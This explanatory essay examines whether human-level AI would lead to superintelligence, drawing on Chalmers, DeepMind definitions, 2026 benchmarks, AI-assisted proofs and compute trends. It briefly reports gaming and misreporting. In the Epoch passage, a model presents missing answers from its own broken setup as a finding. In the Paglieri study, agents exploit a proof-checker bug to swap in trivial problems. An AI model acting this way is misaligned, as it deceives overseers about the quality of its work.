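# From human-level AI to superintelligence: whether one follows from the other, and what this means for catastrophic risk

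## Human-level AI, superintelligence and three senses of "feasible"

Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than any human in nearly all domains. Many of the largest AI developers aim to build human-level AI within the next decade. Debates about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a global scale, depend heavily on whether developers who can build human-level AI could also build superintelligence. In these debates, superintelligence is both a possible cause of disasters and a possible means of preventing them, and it could be neither if AI stops at roughly human level.

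The classic argument that AI would go beyond human level comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design a better machine than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control (a condition quoted in Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020).

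Good's argument begins with a machine that is already far more intelligent than any human. How to get to such a machine from one that matches an ordinary person is a separate question, and the answer depends on how far apart the two machines are.

### Where the levels lie

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+", or greater-than-human AI, is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Three premises link the levels: human-level AI will exist (the equivalence premise), greater-than-human AI will soon follow (the extension premise), and superintelligence will soon follow that (the amplification premise). Good's reasoning supports the amplification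 premise, and the other two need separate arguments. Chalmers measures intelligence by outputs alone, which sets aside the dispute over whether a machine could really understand anything. Little is lost by doing so, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set different thresholds. They define human-level AI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem, so no machine could ever pass. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test,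 under which an AI counts as superintelligent once a large group of humans can add nothing to its performance. They rejected it partly because it invites people to conclude that humans would be obsolete, even though someone must still decide which outputs are worth having.

The inference from human-level AI to superintelligence is easier to make when "human-level" is defined more demandingly. The median person cannot design an AI system, so an AI that matched the median person at everything and exceeded that person at nothing would give its builders unlimited office help but hardly any help with research. They would have to take the next step themselves. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a much higher standard, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that can be done on a computer. Such an AI would give its builders a supply of AI researchers,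 and superintelligence looks much closer from there.

Of the targets beyond human level, greater-than-human AI is the nearest, since a system need only surpass the best individual. Chalmers's mouse comparison places superintelligence much further away and gives no way to tell when a system has reached it, because nobody has a unit for the distance between a mouse and a person. The DeepMind bar is also high, but one could imagine checking it against a problem that had occupied a whole research field for a decade. It is more lenient in one respect, because it counts speed in a system's favour and allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone is no gain in intelligence. A million fast copies of one very good researcher might therefore pass the DeepMind test while falling far short of AI++, and two people could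 agree on every fact about such a system but disagree about whether it was superintelligent.

Neither scheme has a name for a system that is at expert level in every field but above it in none. Such a system would have a breadth of expertise that no human has ever had. Genewein and colleagues allow that it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too, somewhere between their two definitions.

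### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Saying that one system is more intelligent than another assumes that both can be measured on a common scale. Chalmers openly makes this assumption as a simplification. Genewein and colleagues rely on a formal measure proposed by two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's weighted average performance over every task that a computer program could set, from continuing a simple sequence of digits to doing well in a simulated economy with many competitors. A task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the task's weight, so simpler tasks count for more. Some weighting of this sort is necessary because there are infinitely many tasks, and an unweighted average over all of them would be undefined.

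Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, and Genewein and colleagues use it only to make an intuition clearer. The scale is continuous, and the human position on it has no special status. Its top is AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition earns the highest possible score. AIXI is uncomputable, so real systems can only approach it from below. On this view, superintelligence is a region between humans and AIXI, and small disagreements about where that region begins do not matter much.

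Müller objects to placing intelligence on a line at all. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on superintelligence, seem to assume that all intelligent agents can be ordered along one dimension, but Müller complains that neither discusses intelligence at any length. The Legg-Hutter score does put every agent in order, but only by fixing the weight of each task, and someone who cared about different tasks would choose other weights and get another order.

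The ranking of current AI systems can change depending on which ability is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Neither can be called more intelligent overall until somebody decides how much weight to give mathematics relative to software engineering.

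This objection is stronger against the idea of human-level AI than against superintelligence. If one system outperforms another at every task that anyone cares about, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, even if there is no single quantity called intelligence. Definitions of superintelligence come close to that condition, since they require superiority at virtually everything. "Human-level" means as good as a person at *most* tasks, so whether a system qualifies depends on which tasks are counted. A critic could extend the objection to superintelligence by showing that abilities trade off against each other, so that no system could lead in all of them at once. But the DeepMind definition lets a superintelligence be a collective, which can contain specialists in different abilities.

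### Possible, buildable, built

People who call superintelligence feasible may mean that it is physically possible, in the sense that the laws of nature permit a machine that far outperforms every human. They may mean that engineers who could build human-level AI could also build superintelligence, either directly or with the help of AI systems they build along the way. Or they may be predicting that somebody will build it. Writers often fail to distinguish these claims, though the evidence for each is quite different.

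Physical possibility is the easiest of the three senses to defend. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thinking is close to the limits set by physics, and Genewein and colleagues list ways in which digital machines can already exceed brains or could do so with more hardware. A language model can take in several books in seconds. Its owners can copy it along with everything it has learned, pause it, or move it to a faster computer. Anyone who denies that superintelligence is physically possible has to believe that evolution, limited to brains that fit inside a skull, happened to produce the most intelligent system that physics allows. Genewein and colleagues also stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they do not promise that it could cure ageing or restore the climate.

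The claim about engineers assumes that human-level AI exists and concerns what its builders could do next. It could be false even if superintelligence is physically possible. Physics seems to permit a shell of solar collectors around a star, but that doesn't mean a country with a solar panel factory could build one. Engineers might, for example, reach human-level AI by copying the brain in detail, without learning how to improve on it. The first step, from human-level to greater-than-human AI, therefore depends on whether engineers can extend the method that produced human-level AI. The later step, from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence, depends on whether gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

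Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger versions of existing systems, new technical paradigms, large collectives of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. Genewein (2026) writes in *What comes after AGI?* that as such routes take shape, the subject is moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research. Four routes make the case for superintelligence stronger than any one would, as long as they face different obstacles, but a lasting shortage of computing power would slow all four.

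People may be able to build superintelligence and still not build it. Chalmers uses the term "defeater" for anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, meaning that circumstances are unfavourable. For example, a nuclear war could destroy the industry that AI depends on. Others are motivational, meaning that the will is lacking. People might lose interest, or decide that superintelligence would be a bad thing and prevent the research. The distinction is based on a simple view of capacity, in which someone who can do something, wants to enough, and finds conditions reasonably favourable will do it.

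Chalmers defines "defeater" narrowly because if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as one, "absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence" would be trivially true. Suppose that every known method of building AI stops improving a little above human level, however much effort goes in. That would show that the capacity to build superintelligence was never there, so the claim about engineers would be false, and the limit would not count as a defeater. Chalmers admits that part of the boundary is unclear. If superintelligence required more electricity than the world generates, one could say either that engineers lacked the ability to build it or that they had the ability but lacked the power stations.

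The distinction helps sort the evidence, because research on how AI systems improve bears on what engineers could do but cannot establish whether governments will enforce a ban or a war will intervene. Chalmers concedes that considerations internal to AI do not exclude such possibilities. Conversely, a pause or ban that lasted a century would not count against the claim that engineers could build superintelligence, and a ban has a point only if someone could otherwise build it.

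All three claims are separate from claims about speed. Chalmers sets loose time limits of centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, but adds that years would not be unreasonable for the later steps and that some people expect days. Predicted dates in this literature have a poor record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 1996 article that he later marked obsolete, predicted an intelligence explosion by 2021. These errors about timing do not affect Good's reasoning about machines that design machines, which would be just as sound if the process took two hundred years. Chalmers, if anything, erred on the side of caution, writing in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise.

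Genewein and colleagues think progress might keep accelerating for years, or might equally run into the natural limits of current methods by the end of the decade. The pace matters a great deal for the risks, because slow progress gives people time to notice and correct mistakes. But reaching superintelligence over eighty years would confirm the claim about engineers as fully as reaching it over a weekend.

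The pace of AI progress is easy to confuse with the speed at which a machine thinks. A machine may think faster without thinking better, and Chalmers treats an explosion in processing speed and an explosion in intelligence as logically independent, though each would contribute to the other.

### Why "human level" may never be a single moment

AI systems have what researchers call jagged profiles, meaning they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, although the phrase "human-level AI" suggests a single day on which machines catch up with people. Two tests from the autumn of 2026 show how widely one model's performance can vary.

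*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. The answers are easy to check and hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem concerns a quantity from black hole theory. To solve it, a physicist would find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and solve them numerically, taking care at points where they are badly behaved. This took one of that paper's authors about a day.

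GPT-6 Astra, with web access and no human hints, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. It still solved 46 without web search, which suggests that it has memorised much of the research literature. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found that the experts had made the mistakes. Each agent attempted the problems only once, so a difference of a few problems between models means little, but the overall result is hard to dispute. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could even attempt more than a fraction of the set.

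Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" work, meaning that they apply known techniques to a new case. A physicist must also decide which questions are worth asking, turn them into something calculable, and know when to drop a problem that is too hard for a simpler one that is equally interesting. Chandra and colleagues report that current agents are weak at changing direction like this and that, when asked to propose new problems, they dwell on details a human would find dull. These claims come from their own experience, and they have not measured them.

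Epoch AI tried to measure something closer to it by giving models its own staff's work. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the same standards as they do to employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%, although Astra had solved nearly all of the physics set.

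In one failure, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A good research assistant would have suspected the setup. Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. They also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may be getting the easier marks, and a human would have to find and fix the faults in every piece of work.

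Newer models did not change this conclusion. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and even the two models that top Epoch's benchmark index fell short. The result is less damning than it sounds, for two reasons. First, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task before the October round, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try and staff had begun to hand it over. A test that drops tasks as models master them will always show models failing at the tasks that remain. Second, the standard was the work of a skilled research organisation, well above what the median person could produce.

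Neither result disqualifies GPT-6 Astra as human-level under the DeepMind definition, because the median person would score close to zero on the physics problems and would probably do badly at most of Epoch's tasks too. Compared with experts, it is above human level in one test and below it in the other. Mollick, writing about Claude Fable 5.2 and using the expert standard, called it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", even though the definition already left out physical work and dealings with other people. Each of these verdicts is reasonable given its list of tasks. The date on which AI reaches human level will also vary with the list, possibly by years.

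Unevenness also changes the size of the step from human-level to greater-than-human AI. By the time a system's weakest abilities match those of the median person, its strongest will far exceed those of the best person. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Its builders would then have to improve only the lagging abilities to get greater-than-human AI, though these may be lagging because they are hard to improve. Good's argument depends mainly on one ability, designing better AI. If that ability develops ahead of the rest, progress towards superintelligence could begin while the same systems are still bad at other tasks, such as making uncluttered charts, and before anyone agrees that human-level AI has arrived.

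## From human-level AI to AI better than any human

Software rarely stays the best of its kind for long, because somebody improves on it. Chalmers expects human-level AI to go the same way, and he turns this expectation into an argument for the extension premise, the claim that greater-than-human AI will soon follow human-level AI. The argument has three steps:

1. If people build human-level AI, they will build it by an extendible method.
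2. If they build it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield greater-than-human AI.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Steps 2 and 3 are true by this definition, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to dispute step 1, which is about what kind of method will produce human-level AI.

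Step 3 holds only if the method can be extended far enough. Engineers might improve a method enough to get from an average mind to a very bright one, then find nothing more to improve before they match the most intelligent human. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, and Chalmers replied in 2012 that this step needs only a small, finite extension. That extension still has to cross the whole range of human ability.

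In Go, part of that range turned out to be narrow. Programs took only about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best, according to *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from MIRI, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. But professionals are all near the top of the range, and the distance from an average person to the best mathematician is much greater.

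### Which methods are extendible

Step 1 is not trivial, because biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, does not obviously qualify. Chalmers points out that getting better at reproduction does not produce more intelligent children. Genetic engineering might one day change that, and drugs, surgery or implants might make existing brains more intelligent. But he suspects that anything with a biological core would be limited in speed and design in ways that machines would not.

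Teaching is another doubtful case. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument, in which a "superteacher" trains even better teachers and sets off a "teaching explosion". One weakness in the teaching argument is that, although colleges train competent teachers every year, nobody knows how to extend their methods to produce the first superteacher, someone better than every teacher alive.

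Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar defect. An emulation of an ordinary person would be about as intelligent as that person, and beyond a certain point, making it more faithful would not make it more intelligent. This is awkward for Chalmers, because his main argument that human-level AI is possible relies on emulation, a method that may go no further than human level. He argues that the brain is a machine, that engineers will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be a human-level AI. He also argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so too. In 2012 he gave this evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that even if intelligence evolves only by extraordinary luck,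 any beings who wonder about it will live somewhere it did evolve.

He closes the gap by weakening step 1 to require only that human-level AI soon lead to an extendible method, even if it doesn't come directly from one. Researchers could modify emulated brains, study them to learn how thinking works, or put a large cluster of them to work on AI. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about research and does not follow from any definition.

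Three other methods look extendible from the start. Programmers have found ways to improve almost every program ever written, so they could probably improve a hand-written AI. With machine learning, developers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. With artificial evolution, which breeds AI systems through variation and selection, they can improve the selection procedure or run more generations.

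In 2010 Chalmers doubted that hand-written programs would succeed but ruled out none of the other routes. Machine learning now dominates the field, which helps his case. Developers train a large neural network to predict text, train it further by rewarding good results on tasks, and let it reason at length before it answers. They can extend each stage separately. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as text prediction, or more. They also describe a fairly broad consensus that systems built this way still lack some of what human-level AI needs, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Whatever method produces human-level AI will already have been extended many times.

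### Why the argument falls short of proof

A long history of extensions does not guarantee another one. They all took place while AI was still worse than people at many things, and a method could improve steadily up to human level and then level off. Nobody can be certain that a method can be extended past that point until somebody has done it, so the case for step 1 has to be inductive.

There is much firmer evidence that human-level intelligence is possible, because eight billion people have it. There is not yet an example of a single mind, natural or artificial, with higher intelligence. Large organisations outperform individuals, but they do so by combining many minds. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument for intelligence far above human level either, and his case for the extension premise is likewise a judgement of plausibility. If the premise is false, something must stop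 progress at or just above the human level, and he finds the proposed obstacles unconvincing.

### Whether humans are at a ceiling or on a local peak

Humans could be about as intelligent as anything can be only if evolution happened to reach the upper limit. Chalmers points out that even McDermott, who saw little reason to think superintelligence possible, would have been surprised if the minimum intelligence needed to sustain a civilisation were also the maximum possible.

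Evolution also worked under constraints unrelated to the limits of intelligence. MIRI's example is the birth canal, which can widen only so far before it interferes with walking upright. This held back the evolution of larger brains. A brain must also run on whatever food its owner can find, whereas a developer who wants ten times the computing power can, with some engineering difficulty, connect ten times as many chips and pay for the electricity, although computers are still far less energy-efficient than brains. A modern transistor can also switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, but on Chalmers's definition extra speed alone adds no intelligence.

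These constraints explain why evolution might have stopped early, but not how much a bigger brain would have achieved. Elephants have bigger brains than people but have not developed comparable technology. The limit on how much information people can take in and communicate may even have helped them. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people had to develop deep abstractions because this limit is so low compared with what their brains process. A machine that reads whole libraries might never need to form such abstractions. Genewein and colleagues respond that models trained on human writing seem to reason with human abstractions to some degree, but they leave open whether this is enough.

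Perhaps humans are instead on a local peak, where every small change to the design makes it worse even though better designs exist elsewhere. Evolution can get stuck on such peaks. In the human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, and small mutations have never reversed this arrangement. A camera designer puts the wiring behind the sensor. Chalmers calls this "hill-leaping", as opposed to hill-climbing, because the designer sees a promising design some distance away and goes straight to it. He adds that intelligent systems can vary in so many ways that there are probably many paths upward anyway. The local-peak objection works best against brain emulations, which would start on the same peak as brains, while a neural network trained on computer chips starts somewhere else.

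Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design a greater-than-human intelligence. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution do not require this, as developers have since shown by building today's models without understanding in detail how they work. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, and so can never produce superintelligence. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine could be far more intelligent than humans without belonging to a more powerful one.

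So AI would stop improving at exactly the human level only by coincidence or because of an obstacle that engineers can probably get around. A somewhat higher limit is possible, but it would still allow AI to surpass humans.

### Whether AI that learns from people can surpass them

Machine learning might hit a ceiling at human level because language models learn much of what they know from human writing. A model that imitated people perfectly would be only as good as people.

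Even a model that only predicts text can surpass the people who wrote it in some ways. To predict the next measurement in a table, a model needs knowledge of physics that a person copying out the table does not. A model can also combine what millions of authors knew separately. Still, human writing contains no examples of reasoning better than the best human reasoning, so a model has to learn such reasoning from something else.

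Models have also been growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on, and high-quality text may run out later this decade, a problem Genewein and colleagues call the "data wall". Video would last longer. Models can generate training text themselves, but when researchers naively train model after model on such output, the models stop improving and may even get worse. Researchers can avoid this if a model has some way to improve on its first answers, so that the next model learns from better material.

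DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go using a neural network and a search procedure. Given a position, the network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. The search used these suggestions to look several moves ahead, and often found a better move than the network had proposed. The network then learned to suggest the better move straight away, which made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. AlphaZero needed no human games, because the rules of a game determine who has won. MIRI notes that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier system of the same kind, went from no knowledge of Go to surpassing every human player in three days.

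Developers can do something similar with language models wherever a computer can check the answer. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program picks out the ones that work, and the next model trains on those. The program can check computer code by running tests, and it can check mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Genewein and colleagues add simulations and records of AI systems' own interactions as sources of data, and conclude that the data wall may slow progress without blocking it.

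### The proofs of November 2026

If AI can surpass its human teachers by learning from checkable feedback, this should show first in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in the field. It sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and had found a related new result instead. Claude had subagents look for counterexamples to that result and prove it again from scratch.

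On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself that he had found together with Claude. Its 17 million lines are probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Within a day, Lean's users had certified that the proof was correct. They used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it, and they ran the proof through several independent checkers written in different programming languages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists these checks.

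Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain calculations are. The determinant of an n by n grid of numbers is a sum of products, some added and some subtracted, and a shortcut computes it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. The permanent is the same sum with every minus sign changed to a plus. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the best known method takes about 2^n steps.

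The new proofs show that no such shortcut exists. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, in Anthropic's version, any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent must have a size of at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. A fixed power n^k equals exp(k·log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k·log n for every k, so no circuit size given by a fixed power of n is enough to compute the permanent for all n. The bound is still far below 2^n. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

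The Riemann proof is less clear evidence of superhuman ability than its fame suggests, because a person steered the work. According to Alpöge, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Mathematicians are also still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo produced without AI. If it holds up, he has matched what Alpöge and Claude did together.

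VP ≠ VNP is a better test. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. It also quotes Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, who considers the advance far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. On the day the two proofs were announced, three computer scientists posted a fast new algorithm for finding the minimum-weight way to connect a network, another problem that had been open for decades. They credited its main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model and described their own part as verifying and simplifying.

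A result from the following day is the most direct evidence against the idea that models can only repeat what people think, because it contradicted a common expert view. With the best possible method, the number of steps needed to multiply two n by n grids of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, and researchers had sought the value of ω since the late 1960s. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that over the decades his colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that it was 2.

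### The abstraction barrier

A sceptic can accept all these results and still maintain that AI has only become very good at combining ideas people already had. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis proposed by one of them, Alexander Lerchner. Today's models get concepts such as force and causality ready-made from human writing. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because that takes an agent who experiences the physical world and connects symbols to it. If he is right, a single AI might remain at roughly human level and beat people only on speed and memory.

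Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as it gets now, but with only the science that people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They are probably right, but even the cleverest person of 1650, with only a library to work from, would not have arrived at relativity. That took more than two centuries, many scientists and many experiments. A fairer test would be whether the model, given the use of a telescope, could take the next step from Kepler's planetary laws to universal gravitation.

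The 2026 proofs offer a partial test. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" that a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If they are right, Alpöge and Claude's proof should contain something new, but nobody can yet say what it is. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

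The VP ≠ VNP papers are easier to assess. Aaronson's first impression was that both begin with a highly nontrivial way of compressing the problem and finish with diagonalisation, a method that dates back to the nineteenth century. A lot of human mathematics also combines a new technique with an old one. Lerchner could call this recombination, but if recombination is enough to settle problems that specialists had failed to solve for more than forty years, then AI could go well beyond human level without crossing the abstraction barrier.

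Mathematics cannot settle the matter for the physical sciences, where new concepts have to be tested by experiment. Genewein and colleagues call this the "embodied bottleneck". An AI might propose a biological mechanism in seconds and then have to wait weeks for the cells needed to test it to grow. They infer that a critical abstraction barrier could limit AI progress to the pace of experimental science. That would slow AI down, but it would not keep AI at human level, because human scientists have to wait for the same experiments.

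### Fields without a quick check

Most of the tasks that greater-than-human AI would have to excel at have no equivalent of Lean. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. GPT-6 Astra's uneven results in physics and on Epoch AI's own work are consistent with this. MIRI points out that once people have automated a task, computers have usually gone on to do it far better than humans. That record does not refute Williams's suggestion, because MIRI's recent examples are board games and protein structure prediction, where right answers are fairly easy to recognise.

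Success in one field could spread to others in two ways. Skills might transfer, so that a model that has learned to catch its own errors in proofs also catches them in legal arguments. Or developers might build checks for more fields, using simulations or other AI models as judges. But AI systems find and exploit flaws in automated checks. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

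If this can happen in mathematics, it will be harder to prevent elsewhere. The Lean community could certify the Riemann proof because experts had agreed beforehand on exactly what counted as success. Nobody can define a good company strategy or a good peace treaty that exactly, and the results may take years to appear. Genewein and colleagues warn that measuring general ability beyond human level is an unsolved problem that could slow AI progress.

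But slow and ambiguous feedback handicaps people too. A diplomat may negotiate a handful of major treaties in a career and never learn how the alternatives would have turned out. In such fields, the best humans may fall much further short of the best possible performance than they do in chess, which would make them easier to overtake. An AI could also learn from the pooled records of thousands of cases, more than any person has time to study. It is still unknown whether this would make up for the lack of a quick way to check results, and the answer probably differs by field.

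## Superintelligence from speed and numbers

Even if no AI ever reasons better than a capable person, the owners of a human-level AI could copy it, run the copies faster than human speed, and let them pool what they learn. Large human organisations already do things that none of their members could do alone, and an organisation of AI copies might outdo any human organisation. This route to superintelligence requires a great deal of computing power and problems that many workers can divide among themselves.

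### Faster, more numerous or better

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, each form could eventually lead to the other two, so all three could ultimately bring about the same things even though they differ in what they can do directly.

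Speed is usually more useful than numbers. Someone who thought ten times as fast would find a fact online in about a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would. A group also has to divide the work and spend time communicating. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind could therefore do almost anything a comparable group could. A possible exception is work that benefits from a mixture of knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

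In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought "strong superhumanity" would require a differently built mind and would differ profoundly from the weak kind.

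The dog example shows that extra time cannot make up for a missing ability, but it is less persuasive about human-level AI. People already have the ability that matters most here, which is to record what they work out so that others can build on it. A thousand years of human thought produced most of modern mathematics. An AI that worked a hundred times as fast as a person would get through a decade's work in about five weeks. It would have ideas that humans would otherwise have reached much later, even if it never had one that was beyond every human.

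### What more computing power adds

Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. The most obvious is thinking speed, since a model with more computing power can work through its steps faster or follow many lines of thought in parallel. It can also take in and produce information faster. Its working memory, the material it can use at one time, can grow far beyond a person's. Today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.

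More computers also make it possible to run more copies of an AI. Because a copy includes everything the original has learned, developers could train one AI as a specialist through many lifetimes of simulated experience, then run as many copies as they had work for. An AI might also move between computers while running, or spread its parts over several kinds of machine.

Copies of an AI can share experience in a way that people cannot. A neural network learns through small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that make up its program. If many copies start with the same weights, each can calculate adjustments from its own experience, and developers can average these and apply the result to every copy. A surgeon, by contrast, has to teach a new technique to each trainee separately. Sharing records of experience instead is less reliable, because an AI that studies another agent's decisions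 may be unable to tell which actions caused which results.

Extra computing power increases the number of AI copies more easily than their speed. Twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies, but they won't make a copy think faster if each step of its reasoning depends on the one before. Similarly, the economist Phil Trammell notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but that shortening each one takes technical advances such as faster chips.

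### How fast computing power is growing

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, which has the same effect as three times as much hardware. Together these give

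1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

times as much effective compute each year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every copy of an AI that developers can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people.

Small errors in the yearly rate become very large over a decade. Some recent estimates put the gain from algorithms at 6 times a year instead of 3, which would double the yearly growth in effective compute and multiply the ten-year total by about a thousand. The hardware trend is the most certain of the three because it has lasted longest. The figures for algorithms come largely from measuring how much less computing it now takes to match an old result, such as the performance of a 2012 image-recognition system. The savings may be different for tasks at the limit of what AI can do.

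Investment is the factor least likely to keep growing for ten years. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026). Its spending was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling, both faster than the long-run trend. But if Anthropic's spending grew by a factor of only 2.5 each year, after a decade it would reach about $380 trillion a year, several times current world output.

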